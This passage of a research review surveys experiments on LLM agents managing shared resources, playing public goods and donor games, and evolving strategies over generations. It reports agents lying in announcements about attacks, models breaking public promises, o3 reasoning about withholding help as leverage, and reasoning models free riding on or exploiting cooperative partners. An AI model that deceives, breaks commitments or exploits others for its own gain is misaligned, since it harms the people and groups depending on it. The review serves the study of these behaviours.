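Shen and colleagues combined the results into a single sustainability score, with three quarters of the weight on survival time, survival rate and overuse, and the rest on total harvest and equality. In groups of three, GPT-4.1 scored between 81 and 82 points higher when all relationships were positive than when all were negative. Positive relationships led to higher scores in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and relationship type, and in 10 of these the gap was too large to attribute to chance. The exception was Qwen-3-32B with the influence statements.

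The benefit of friendly relationships looked much smaller when Shen and colleagues compared them with saying nothing about relationships. In groups of five, they barely changed GPT-4.1's score. Llama-3.3-70B gained up to 41 points, while GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-3-32B gained in some arrangements and lost in others. Even calling every relationship neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons among groups of three. For GPT-4.1 at least, the large gap between friends and enemies seems to arise mainly because hostility lowers the score.

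It is unclear how much of this damage comes from talk. The agents choose their first harvest before they speak, so hostile instructions can ruin the resource before any agent sends a message. The instructions also directly affect every later harvest.

Friendlier agents may also agree too easily. Shen and colleagues had three models debate difficult multiple-choice questions, again with relationship statements in their instructions. When the models had positive influence on each other, 77% of their initial disagreements ended in unanimity, compared with 34% when the influence was negative. But the unanimous answers were correct less often, 58% of the time compared with 67%. Agents sharing a lake could settle on a wrong fishing limit in the same way.

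### When agents lie

Agents in GovSim can't hide what they caught, because the simulation announces it, but they can mislead each other about what they will do next. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of lying in another game in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*. Twenty agents, all running on GPT-5-mini, each control some polluting industry, some clean industry and a military force. Polluting industry uses up a shared biosphere, and so does any military force that exceeds the agent's clean industry. If the biosphere runs out, everyone loses. Agents can also attack their neighbours and seize their industry.

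The researchers also deceived the agents into believing that clean industry could restore the biosphere, when it could only slow the loss.

In most versions, each agent could announce whom it would attack on the next turn, or that it would attack nobody. Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents then did, and counted any mismatch as a lie. The agents lied in 44% of announcements when their instructions didn't mention lying, and in 65% when the instructions allowed it. In most lies, the agent threatened an attack and then either didn't attack or attacked a different target. Promises of peace followed by an attack made up only 0.4% to 2% of announcements.

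This measure probably overstates deliberate deception, because it counts an agent as a liar even if it sincerely planned an attack and called it off after seeing that its target had grown stronger. The low rate of broken peace promises is easier to interpret and suggests that agents rarely used announcements to set up a surprise attack.

Despite the lies, the biosphere was better protected in runs with announcements. It ran out in 7% of those runs, compared with 40% of runs without announcements, and the average share left at the end was 42% rather than 26%. But fewer agents survived with announcements (35%, compared with 65% without), and there were slightly more attacks.

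When agents had permission to lie, the share of the biosphere remaining rose from 40% to 46%, or from 54% to 61% if they could see how honest their neighbours had been. One possible reason is that battles destroy military forces on both sides, and large military forces use up the biosphere. Attacks were more common with permission to lie, which fits this explanation, but the experiment did not test it.

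The result provides little evidence about lying in a fishery. The announcements were about attacks, so agents could neither agree on how much of the biosphere to use nor lie about keeping such an agreement.

When Bhandary and colleagues gave agents accurate information about how much of the biosphere remained, groups that started with a large stock preserved 57% of it, compared with 73% when they didn't know. The agents may have been less careful because they could see that plenty was left. In the abstract, Bhandary and colleagues write that this information reduced depletion, which contradicts their detailed results.

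### When is a promise worth something?

Talk is most useful when agents will meet again and everyone hears what they say. In a game played only once, an agent faces no later penalty for breaking its word. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested leading models in such games and found that they broke public promises in 56.6% of scenarios. In games with two possible actions, they took more than 70% of the opportunities to gain by breaking a promise. Their written reasoning usually showed no awareness that they were breaking one.

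Talk had a much better effect in the repeated two-action games of *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026). It reduced how often agents switched actions from 63.8% to 18.9% and raised their average payoffs. The two experiments used different set-ups, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, but the contrast is what one would expect if agents take into account how others will respond.

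Public messages raise cooperation more reliably than private ones. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), the average cooperation rate was 59% with no messages, 70% with only private messages and 92% when agents could speak publicly. Gemini cooperated less with private messages (31.5%) than with none (55.5%). The proposed explanation is that private messages allow side deals, while public ones create norms that the group follows. Qwen did not show the same benefit from open discussion. Its cooperation rate was only 62% even with every channel available, and it lied while failing to cooperate.

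*Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) found that mutual cooperation in a two-agent game fell as message delays grew, then rose again at longer delays. An agreement that works when agents reply immediately may fail when they respond at different speeds.

For talking to help, the agents also have to discuss the behaviour that causes the problem. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) put five agents in charge of a Mars settlement, where they had to spend resources on shared upkeep. The group survived in 81% of runs with discussion and 71% without. The agents talked a lot about upkeep and spent more on it when they could talk, but they very rarely discussed the "dirty cards" that players could choose at the group's expense.

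Talk may matter less to players who already understand how to protect a resource. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), people harvested apples that grew back more slowly when few were left. Over a long game, people did about equally well with and without communication and tended to leave at least one apple on each tree. Groups of language-model agents exhausted the apples even in a shorter game with faster regrowth.

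## Does stronger reasoning make agents more cooperative?

In GovSim, better reasoning seemed to help agents cooperate. Piatti and colleagues found that models with higher scores on short reasoning problems usually made the resource last longer. Van Erven and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did better than general-purpose models of similar size. But when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had models play a public goods game, reasoning models contributed less than ordinary ones, and one reasoning model contributed little or nothing in most rounds.

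The original GovSim experiment compared more capable models with less capable ones, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones. None of the successful models in the original GovSim experiment was a reasoning model. GPT-4o, an ordinary model, did well in both games, as did DeepSeek-V3, which Curvo and colleagues tested in the fishery.

### A public goods game with a choice of groups

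Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted the experiment in which Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let people choose whether to live under a system of punishment. Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds, and each round has three steps:

1. Each agent joins either a group with sanctions or a group without them.
2. Each agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to its group's pot. The simulation multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally among the group's members.
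3. Each agent receives another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group can spend on one another. One token buys either a reward that gives the recipient 1 token or a punishment that takes away 3.

The agents can't talk, and the simulation renumbers them every round, so they can't build a reputation or reciprocate with a particular partner. The instructions don't state a goal.

Each agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes, and 40 if nobody contributes. When all seven agents are in the same group, a contributed token returns about 0.23 tokens to the agent who gave it, so an agent that keeps all 20 tokens gains 15.4. In the sanctioning group, the other six agents can cancel this gain by spending one token each on punishment, which takes 18 tokens from the free rider.

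The table shows averages over all rounds. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted an agent as a free rider in any round where it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| | Tokens contributed | Free riding | Joined sanctioning group | Tokens earned per round | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | – | 92.9% (final round) | – | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 0% | 99.6% | 46.8 | 0.06 |
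| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 0% | 58.9% | 41.4 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 0% | 98.5% | 45.7 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 0% | 97.5% | 48.1 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.57 | 29.5% | 70.5% | 37.0 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 7.2% | 42.9% | 43.7 | 0.22 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.24 | 51.4% | 47.6% | 43.5 | 0.08 |
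| o1-mini | 5.39 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 39.8 | 0.60 |

The last five rows are reasoning models. Llama-3.3-70B contributed slightly more than people had, while o1-mini contributed about a quarter of its tokens.

Higher contributions didn't always mean higher earnings, because punishment destroys tokens. A reward moves one token from one agent to another, but a punishment takes a total of four tokens from the two agents. GPT-4o's agents hardly ever punished, and they earned more than Llama's agents despite contributing five fewer tokens. o3-mini at high effort earned 37 tokens a round, less than if nobody had contributed or punished. With the same contributions and no punishment, it would have earned about 47.5.

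Every model gave out more rewards than punishments, whereas people had done the opposite. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues question whether the models understand deterrence. Llama's agents had little to punish, because nearly all of them contributed generously. But o1-mini and o1-preview also preferred rewards, even though their groups contained many free riders.

### How the groups changed

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found four patterns over the 15 rounds. In one, the four ordinary models became more cooperative. One Llama agent, for instance, contributed 10 tokens in the first round, 18 in the third and all 20 by the sixth.

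o1-mini became less cooperative. One of its agents started in the sanctioning group and contributed 10 tokens, but other members punished it so heavily that it ended the round about 10.7 tokens down. It then moved to the group without sanctions and contributed nothing. In later rounds, it justified staying there by pointing to this early loss.

At low and medium effort, o3-mini barely changed. One agent contributed exactly 10 tokens in every round and explained that this kept to the group's norm. In the last pattern, o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini swung between cooperation and free riding. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford to run these two configurations only once, so it's unclear whether the swings are typical.

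The agents had to explain each decision, and GPT-4o sorted the explanations into 15 types. When explaining how much they contributed, agents in the increasingly cooperative groups mentioned encouraging cooperation 91.5% of the time, compared with 28.1% for o1-mini. o1-mini gave free riding as a reason in 28.3% of its explanations, compared with 0.1% for the cooperative agents. o1-mini also cited the Nash equilibrium more often, meaning a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own.

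The cooperative models weren't necessarily unselfish. When choosing a group, both the cooperative agents and o1-mini mentioned increasing their own payoff about 94% of the time. The cooperative agents usually presented contributing as a way to earn more, because it might encourage others to contribute or to reward them.

Explanations like these are weak evidence of what caused the decisions. An agent that has decided to contribute nothing is likely to describe its choice as free riding, whatever the actual reason. In one round, an o1-preview agent explained why it should contribute all 20 tokens and then contributed 10.

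### Was reasoning the cause?

All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of reasoning from that of one company's training. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini provide a partial check, since they also came from OpenAI and contributed more than any of the reasoning models. But OpenAI may have changed other parts of its training when it developed the reasoning models.

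o3-mini's average contribution rose with reasoning effort, from 9.28 tokens at low effort to 11.07 at medium and 12.57 at high, so more reasoning doesn't always reduce cooperation. At medium effort, its agents never free rode and always chose the sanctioning group. They contributed less than the ordinary models mainly because they settled on giving half.

The ordinary models also did some reasoning. Every agent had to write down its reasons before its decision, and the instructions for choosing a group told all of them to reason deeply. The experiment therefore compares models specially trained in long reasoning with models that reasoned briefly.

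Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues checked their results by changing the rules for Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, with one run per change. Llama kept contributing at least 85% of its tokens. o1-mini continued to free ride, and when the multiplier rose to 2.5, its contribution fell to 1.4 tokens. Describing the game as a community project reduced o1-mini's free riding from 69% to 46%. These checks suggest that the contrast between the two models is real, but they did not include reasoning models from other companies.

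### Calculated greed

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested models from four companies. Its title comes from a 2012 study in which people who decided quickly contributed more to a public good than people who took their time. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret that finding, but it suggested that reasoning might make language models less generous too.

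Li and Shirado began with a one-round public goods game. Each of four players has 100 points and contributes either all or none of them. The simulation doubles the pot and splits it equally, so a contributor gets 50 points back and gives 50 to each of the others. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of 100 trials, but in only 33% when it had to write out 15 reasoning steps first. Most of the drop occurred within the first five or six steps. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and choose again also reduced cooperation, by 57.7%.

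In one of the five-step answers, GPT-4o compared the outcomes and then ended with a step about protecting its own interest, although the instructions did not call for one.

Li and Shirado then compared reasoning and ordinary versions of four models. They used the public goods game and a one-round prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting (refusing to cooperate) whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

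| Ordinary version / reasoning version | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |

All four reasoning versions also gave away less than their non-reasoning counterparts when they could share points with a partner, so the earlier result is probably not specific to OpenAI's models. But the size of the effect varied greatly, and it was smallest for Claude. The Claude comparison also best isolates the effect of reasoning, because Li and Shirado used the same model with its thinking mode on or off. The other pairs are separately released models that may differ in more than reasoning.

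DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated here, even without extended reasoning, but it never free rode in the 15-round game. The same model can therefore look selfish in one public goods game and cooperative in another.

Reasoning had a less consistent effect on punishment. When another player took points from a third party, GPT-4o paid to punish the taker in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. Gemini's reasoning version also punished less than its ordinary version, but for DeepSeek and Claude the direction of the effect varied by game.

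Li and Shirado tested GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four over ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o started by cooperating 95% of the time and o1 20%. Their rates then moved closer together, and cooperation ended below 50%. Within a mixed group, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

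Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning models may be competitive because they were trained with techniques first developed for zero-sum games such as poker, but they offer no direct evidence for this. A simpler explanation is that free riding is the correct answer for a selfish player in a one-round game, and models trained to solve problems are more likely to find it. The ten-round result is harder to justify as self-interest, because groups of o1 earned much less than they could have.

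### Newer models

The difference in cooperation between reasoning and ordinary models has become less clear. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models almost always defected in one-round dilemmas, with or without reasoning.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games, including ten about cooperation. Turning on reasoning made little difference in two direct comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without its thinking mode and 26.5% with it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40% of the time either way.

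A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability. OpenAI's small models became less cooperative over successive generations, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's models became more cooperative, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. These opposite trends suggest that better reasoning does not always reduce cooperation.

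Affonso emphasises the gap between GPT-5 Nano's cooperation rate of 1.5% and Claude Opus 4.6's 71.5%, but Claude Opus 4.6 played only against fixed strategies, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other language models. Among the other models that faced only fixed strategies, GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 56.2%. The differences between companies are still substantial in this group, but much smaller than the gap Affonso emphasises.

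Other results count against a general trend towards free riding. In Bin Tareaf's repeated public goods game, seven of eleven models contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed the same amount, and one contributed less. Cooperation can also collapse without explicit reasoning. In one dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning turned off cooperated 87% of the time when shown no past rounds and 25% when shown 80.

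### When restraint pays

Better reasoning could lead the same selfish agent to conserve fish in GovSim and contribute nothing in a one-round public goods game, which would help reconcile the two results. Overfishing in GovSim reduces the agent's own future catch, while an agent that contributes in a one-round public goods game gives up points and gets nothing later in return.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, has behaved much like this. Silverio and colleagues got it to fish sustainably in GovSim. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma described in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), it started defecting once it concluded that its partner always cooperated. It could keep exploiting a partner that never retaliated, but overfishing would have depleted the lake.

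Larger models provide similar evidence. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) included a game in which a player always did best for itself by cooperating. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, all with reasoning, almost always cooperated. Older models without reasoning did so less reliably. The two generations also differed in training data, size and safety training, so reasoning may not be the whole explanation.

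Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour in Affonso's ten-round games also fits. The instructions stated the number of rounds. Gemini cooperated more than half the time through round nine, then never in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate. But Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, which selfish planning doesn't explain. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake or may simply not work backwards from the end of the game.

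The explanation fits the 15-round public goods game less well. An agent would earn 52 tokens a round in a fully cooperative sanctioning group, compared with 40 among free riders in the other group, so a selfish agent that planned ahead would have good reason to help build a cooperative sanctioning group. o1-mini's agents mostly avoided the sanctioning group and earned less than 40, which looks more like short-sighted selfishness.

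Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, found this kind of short-sighted calculation in small reasoning models playing a 30-round prisoner's dilemma. Both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Qwen3-8B sometimes let p stand for the chance that its partner would cooperate, and compared its expected points in the current round:

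cooperate: 3p

defect: 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1

Defecting gives more points for every value of p, so the model defected. This reasoning is correct for one round, but it leaves out the possibility that defecting now will make the partner less likely to cooperate later.

Jung and colleagues then added one sentence to the instructions, reminding the model that the best choice for a single round may not give the highest total over the whole game. Before the change, Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 percentage points more often with generous partners than with exploitative ones. Afterwards, the difference was 80 points, and its cooperation with generous partners stayed high throughout the game. The added sentence did not improve the behaviour of an ordinary Llama model.

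This is the most direct evidence that a short horizon, rather than reasoning itself, can cause a reasoning model to defect. But it comes from one small model in a two-player game, and the reminder comes close to pointing out the model's mistake. Every agent in GovSim gets a similar hint, because the goal in its instructions is income over many months. The public goods experiments had no such instruction. Li and Shirado told their agents only that future interaction was uncertain, so part of the contrast between the games may come from the wording.

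If models were planning ahead selfishly, they should also cooperate less when the game is likely to end soon. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) found that Gemini did, defecting unconditionally when each round had a 75% chance of being the last. But OpenAI's models became more forgiving as the chance of the game ending rose from 10% to 25%. Tewolde and colleagues found that changing the chance of another round made little difference to cooperation in their repeated games. More reasoning also didn't reliably protect the shared electricity reserve that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested, even though patient, selfish players would have preserved it.

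Some failures to cooperate don't follow from the payoffs. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents could help one another at no cost to themselves, yet OpenAI's o3 often planned to withhold help and use it to bargain. Its private reasoning contained 373 uses of terms such as "leverage" and "negotiate", although the task involved no market. GPT-4.1-mini almost never reasoned this way, but it also performed poorly because it wasn't competent at the task.

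## Can cooperation grow over generations of agents?

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether a population of agents becomes more cooperative when newcomers learn from the agents that did best. In their donor game, half of the agents survive each generation and new agents replace the rest. The new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Of the three 2024 models tested, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average, and its cooperation rose in three of five runs.

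### How one generation teaches the next

Each population consists of 12 agents that all run on the same model. A run has these steps:

1. Each agent reads the rules, thinks briefly about what would succeed, and sums up its strategy in one sentence.
2. The agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds of the donor game, alternately giving units and receiving double what a partner gives.
3. The six agents with the most units survive and keep their strategies.
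4. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and final scores, then modify this advice to create their own.
5. All 12 agents start again with 10 units. The run ends after ten generations.

An agent that receives in the last round has an advantage, because it has no later round where it must decide how much to give. Vallinder and Hughes cancelled this out by having every generation play the game twice, with the roles swapped the second time, and ranking the agents by their average score.

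Cultural evolution requires strategies to vary, to pass from one agent to another, and to spread or vanish according to their success. Here, strategies vary because the model picks its words with some randomness, so 12 copies of one model write 12 different strategies. Strategies pass on when newcomers read the survivors' advice, and less successful ones can vanish because the poorer half of agents are removed. Vallinder and Hughes see this as a simplified picture of how AI agents will change in practice, as users abandon agents that do worse than other people's and companies release new versions.

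Before giving, a donor sees how many units its partner has and a chain of up to three earlier donations. In round 4, for example, it might learn that its partner A gave 60% of its units to B in round 3, that B gave 50% to C in round 2, and that C gave 50% to D in round 1. B's and C's donations help the donor judge A's, since A may have had a good reason to give little if B had been selfish. Vallinder and Hughes wanted to provide just enough information for a norm of justified punishment to develop. In informal tests, the models they tried couldn't use a full history.

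The rule that no two agents meet twice can't have held exactly over 12 rounds, because each of the 12 agents has only 11 others to meet. Repeat meetings probably made little difference, since donors aren't shown a record of their own past encounters and so have almost no way to return a favour to a particular partner.

### Why small differences in generosity matter so much

The main measure of cooperation is the average number of units agents hold after the last round. Each recipient gets double what the donor gives and can pass those units on, so the total can grow like compound interest.

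Suppose that every agent gives the same share f of its units whenever it is the donor. D is what an agent holds when it is about to give, and R is what an agent holds when it is about to receive. The two swap roles after each round, so

new D = R + 2fD

new R = (1 − f)D

Both start at 10. If agents give everything, D is 30 after the first round and doubles in every later round, reaching 61,440 after the twelfth. The other half of the agents have just given away all they had, so the average is 30,720. The same calculation for other shares gives these results:

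| Share given each time | Average units after 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 40% | 172 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 60% | 931 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Agents that give 80% end up with more than 30 times as much as agents that give 40%, so a large gap between two models' scores can come from a much smaller difference in how they behave.

Survival depends on an agent's rank, and generosity lowers that rank unless others reward it. If all the other agents gave half, whatever their partners had done, a single agent that gave nothing would end with about 778 units, averaged over the two games, while the others would have about 394. It would survive, and newcomers would read its strategy as advice from a top performer. Cooperation can therefore last only if donors give less to agents that have given little.

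The instructions add to this tension because they tell agents to maximise their units but also say that the best-performing half will survive. An agent that cares mainly about surviving has a reason not to enrich its rivals. The experiment doesn't show how much the statement about survival affected each model.

### What happened with three models from 2024

Vallinder and Hughes ran each model five times. The approximate scores for Claude and Gemini below come from Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, a podcast interview with the two researchers. The limit for GPT-4o comes from the scale of a chart in a shorter 2025 version of their paper.

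| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend over ten generations | Rose in three of five runs | No clear trend | Fell in all five runs |
| Average final units | About 3,000 to 5,000 | A few hundred | Under 40 |
| Change in share donated per generation, best run | +4.35% | +1.23% | −1.65% |
| Cost of one run | $10.21 | $0.09 | $6.90 |

If every agent had given the same share each time, Claude's scores would correspond to donating 70% to 80%, and GPT-4o's to donating about 20% or less. Giving perhaps four times as large a share made Claude's agents roughly a hundred times as rich as GPT-4o's. They still earned no more than about a sixth of what they would have earned with full cooperation.

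Results varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. In the three Claude runs where cooperation grew, agents in the first generation gave an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their units. In the two where it didn't, they gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population needs a minimum level of initial generosity to avoid mutual defection.

Such a threshold is plausible, because agents that base their donations on what they see others give tend to preserve whatever level they start from. But five runs are too few to establish one. Even if initial generosity had no effect, the two failed runs would be the two least generous by chance one time in ten. The failures also make it hard to accept the claim in the paper's discussion that Claude "reliably generates cooperative communities".

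Chance strongly affects a population of 12, because a few unusually stingy strategies in the first generation can shape what every later generation learns. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) examines such random drift among language models and reports that larger populations suppress it. Vallinder and Hughes did not vary their population size. In several Gemini runs, cooperation improved for a few generations and then collapsed, which could be due to chance or to selfish strategies taking over.

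The differences between the models persisted when recipients got 1.5 or 3 times the donation instead of twice. Claude's cooperation still grew, Gemini's changed little and GPT-4o's still fell. This is a fairly demanding check, because full cooperation would have earned the average agent about 1,080 units with the lower multiplier and about 3.5 million with the higher one.

### How the strategies changed

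All three models wrote more complicated strategies as the generations passed, Claude most of all. One Claude agent in the first generation planned to give 40% at first, and after that the average of the three donations it could see, with a minimum of 10% and a maximum of 70%. Vallinder and Hughes compare this with the strategy of a randomly chosen Claude agent from the tenth generation, which opens with "a 62% donation" and then follows a formula containing more than a dozen numbers. Its main part is

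donation = 0.76A + 0.19B + 0.05C + 19

A is the percentage the partner gave, B is the percentage given by the agent who received the partner's donation, and C is the percentage given by the next agent in the chain. The result must be between 28% and 89%.

The 19 points at the end raise giving a lot. If everyone follows the early strategy and starts at 40%, they keep giving 40%. If everyone follows the late one, they give 62% in the first round, 81% in the second and the maximum of 89% from the third onwards. This assumes they rescale the weights while the chain is still short.

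The late strategy also has a separate penalty for partners that gave less than 24%. It is mild, since a partner that gave nothing still receives 25% of the donor's units, but it makes free riding a losing strategy. If everyone else followed the late strategy, an agent that never gave anything would end with about 5,400 units, while the others would have about 9,700. These figures leave out some minor adjustments in the formula.

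GPT-4o's agents became more cautious. One first-generation agent opened with 20%, while a tenth-generation agent opened with 6% and capped itself at 42%. Another late strategy started at 1% "to maximize initial resource conservation". Gemini's strategies rarely included numbers. One from the tenth generation includes a "dynamic forgiveness factor" but no explanation of how to calculate it.

Complexity was not always useful. The late-generation Claude agent planned to give more in the final 14% of rounds, although no agent knew how many rounds there would be.

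### Did the agents learn justified punishment?

The chain of donations let agents check whether a low donation had gone to a selfish partner, which image scoring ignores.

When Vallinder and Hughes shortened the chain to one donation, Claude's cooperation increased less and Gemini's disappeared. The longer chain evidently helped, and they suggest that agents may have used the extra information to apply a more complex norm, or simply to judge better how generous the population was.

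The late Claude formula supports the second reason. Suppose A gave B only 25%. This was justified punishment if B had given nothing, but not if B had given 89%. With C's donation also at 89%, A receives 42% under the formula in the first case and 59% in the second. B's selfishness should excuse A's low donation, but here it reduces what A receives.

The researchers saw the same problem beyond this one agent's strategy. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Hughes described preliminary tests in which Claude penalised agents for giving nothing, whether they were punishing a free rider or free riding themselves. Claude's populations therefore seem to have sustained cooperation without the norm the chain was designed to enable. In theory, this leaves them vulnerable to free riders, because agents lose income for punishing them.

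### Adding an option to punish

In another version of the game, donors could also spend some of their units to take away twice as many from the recipient. The instructions included a warning that others might punish them too.

Gemini's agents used the punishment option in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o's in 1.65% and Claude's in 0.06%. Gemini's average resources fell sharply, while GPT-4o's changed little. Punishment lowers resources because each unit spent on it removes three from the population's total, whereas each unit donated adds one. Units destroyed early also can't be donated and doubled later.

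Claude's resources rose, and more of its runs showed substantial growth. Vallinder and Hughes write in their abstract that Claude "can make use of" costly punishment to achieve higher scores, but its agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters. With two games per generation, five runs contain 7,200 encounters, so that is about four punishments in total.

The agents can't have learned much from so few punishments. If the option to punish did help, it must have worked mainly through the instructions, either because agents took the threat seriously when they wrote their strategies or because the mention of punishment made them think more about fairness. The rise could also be luck, since Claude's results varied widely from run to run even without punishment. More runs would help settle this. Gemini's result is more informative, because it shows that a population can destroy much of its own wealth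 when its agents punish often without building cooperation.

### Why did Claude's agents become more generous?

Vallinder and Hughes consider three explanations. Claude agents may start out more generous. They may punish free riders well enough for generous agents to survive more often. Or new Claude agents may tend to write more generous strategies than the ones they have read, regardless of which agents survived.

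Initial generosity is probably not enough to make cooperation grow over generations. In the best runs, Claude's first generation was not much more generous than Gemini's. In the interview, Vallinder described a test in which he gave every agent the same personality, chosen to encourage cooperation. GPT-4o's agents became far more generous, but their generosity didn't increase over the generations. Reminding agents that others might return their cooperation had surprisingly little effect on GPT-4o.

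The evidence for selection comes from each model's best run. In six of the ten generations of Claude's run, the survivors had been more generous than the agents that dropped out. Vallinder and Hughes describe this effect as quite weak, and six out of ten is close to what chance would produce. In GPT-4o's run, the survivors had been more generous in only two generations. Selection looks more convincing as an explanation of GPT-4o's decline, because the more generous agents usually dropped out.

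The same runs also show signs of a bias in rewriting. New Claude agents often gave more than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents often gave less. The 2025 version of the paper attributes Claude's success to initial generosity and the survival of generous agents, and doesn't mention this bias as a possible third explanation.

Selection and rewriting are hard to separate because both affect every new generation. Half of its members are survivors and half are newcomers. If each agent always gave a fixed share, the average donation would change by

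S + M/2

S is how much more the survivors give than their whole generation did, and M is how much more the newcomers give than the survivors. If the survivors are 2 percentage points above the average and the newcomers are 4 points above the survivors, the average rises by 4 points, 2 from selection and 2 from rewriting.

These agents adjust their donations to their partners' records, so the same strategy produces larger donations in a more generous population. The donations Vallinder and Hughes recorded therefore reflect both an agent's strategy and the population around it. They say a rigorous test would compare new agents' strategies against a fixed background population, and leave this for future work.

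Another test would be to choose the survivors at random. If donations still rose, rewriting alone could explain the growth. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) uses this approach with language models that rewrite computer programs. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) point out the gap in the donor-game experiment. Their own experiment, on a different task, includes a control without selection.

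Newcomers may be deliberately rewriting strategies to be more generous. They see the survivors' scores and know that the advice comes from the best-performing half, so a model that understands the game might propose larger donations. The reason donations rise still matters, because a population has some protection against arriving selfish agents if generous agents do better than selfish ones. If donations rise only because newcomers keep writing more generous strategies, selfish agents could still prosper at the others' expense.

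### Mixed populations and newer models

In practice, agents built on different models will deal with one another. Vallinder described an unpublished test of a mixed population in the Cognitive Revolution interview. The first generation had four agents from each of the three models, and every later group of six newcomers had two from each model. The mixed population scored only slightly higher than GPT-4o alone, and its scores declined a little over time. Vallinder thinks GPT-4o's agents did well at first by taking advantage of the others, which then became less generous.

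The design made it difficult for cooperation to prevail. A third of the newcomers ran on GPT-4o however well its agents had performed, so more successful cooperators could never fully replace the GPT-4o agents. Vallinder expected that one or two GPT-4o agents would not do well in an established Claude population, because the Claude agents would give them little, but he had not tested this.

No published study appears to have repeated the full game with models from 2025 or 2026, although all 15 runs of the main experiment cost only $86 at 2024 prices. Hughes invited listeners to try the researchers' public code on other models and was especially interested in whether reasoning models could tell just punishment from unjust punishment.

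The closest thing to a replication is *cultural_evolution*, an unfinished software project by CakeCrusher. CakeCrusher rebuilt the game using OpenAI's tools and posted charts from one run with the original settings, but no written findings. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) compares newer models from several companies, but it extends a different study, in which the agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

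The 2024 ranking is a poor guide to how current models would do, because cooperation changed so much between releases in Affonso's tests. Those tests also don't show whether a population of newer models would grow more generous by learning from its survivors.

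## What happens when people copy the most successful agents?

In the donor game, new agents learned from the survivors' written advice. People whose assistants get poor results can learn from others more directly, by switching to the model or instructions that a more successful friend uses. If selfish assistants do better for their owners, they can spread this way until everyone is worse off.

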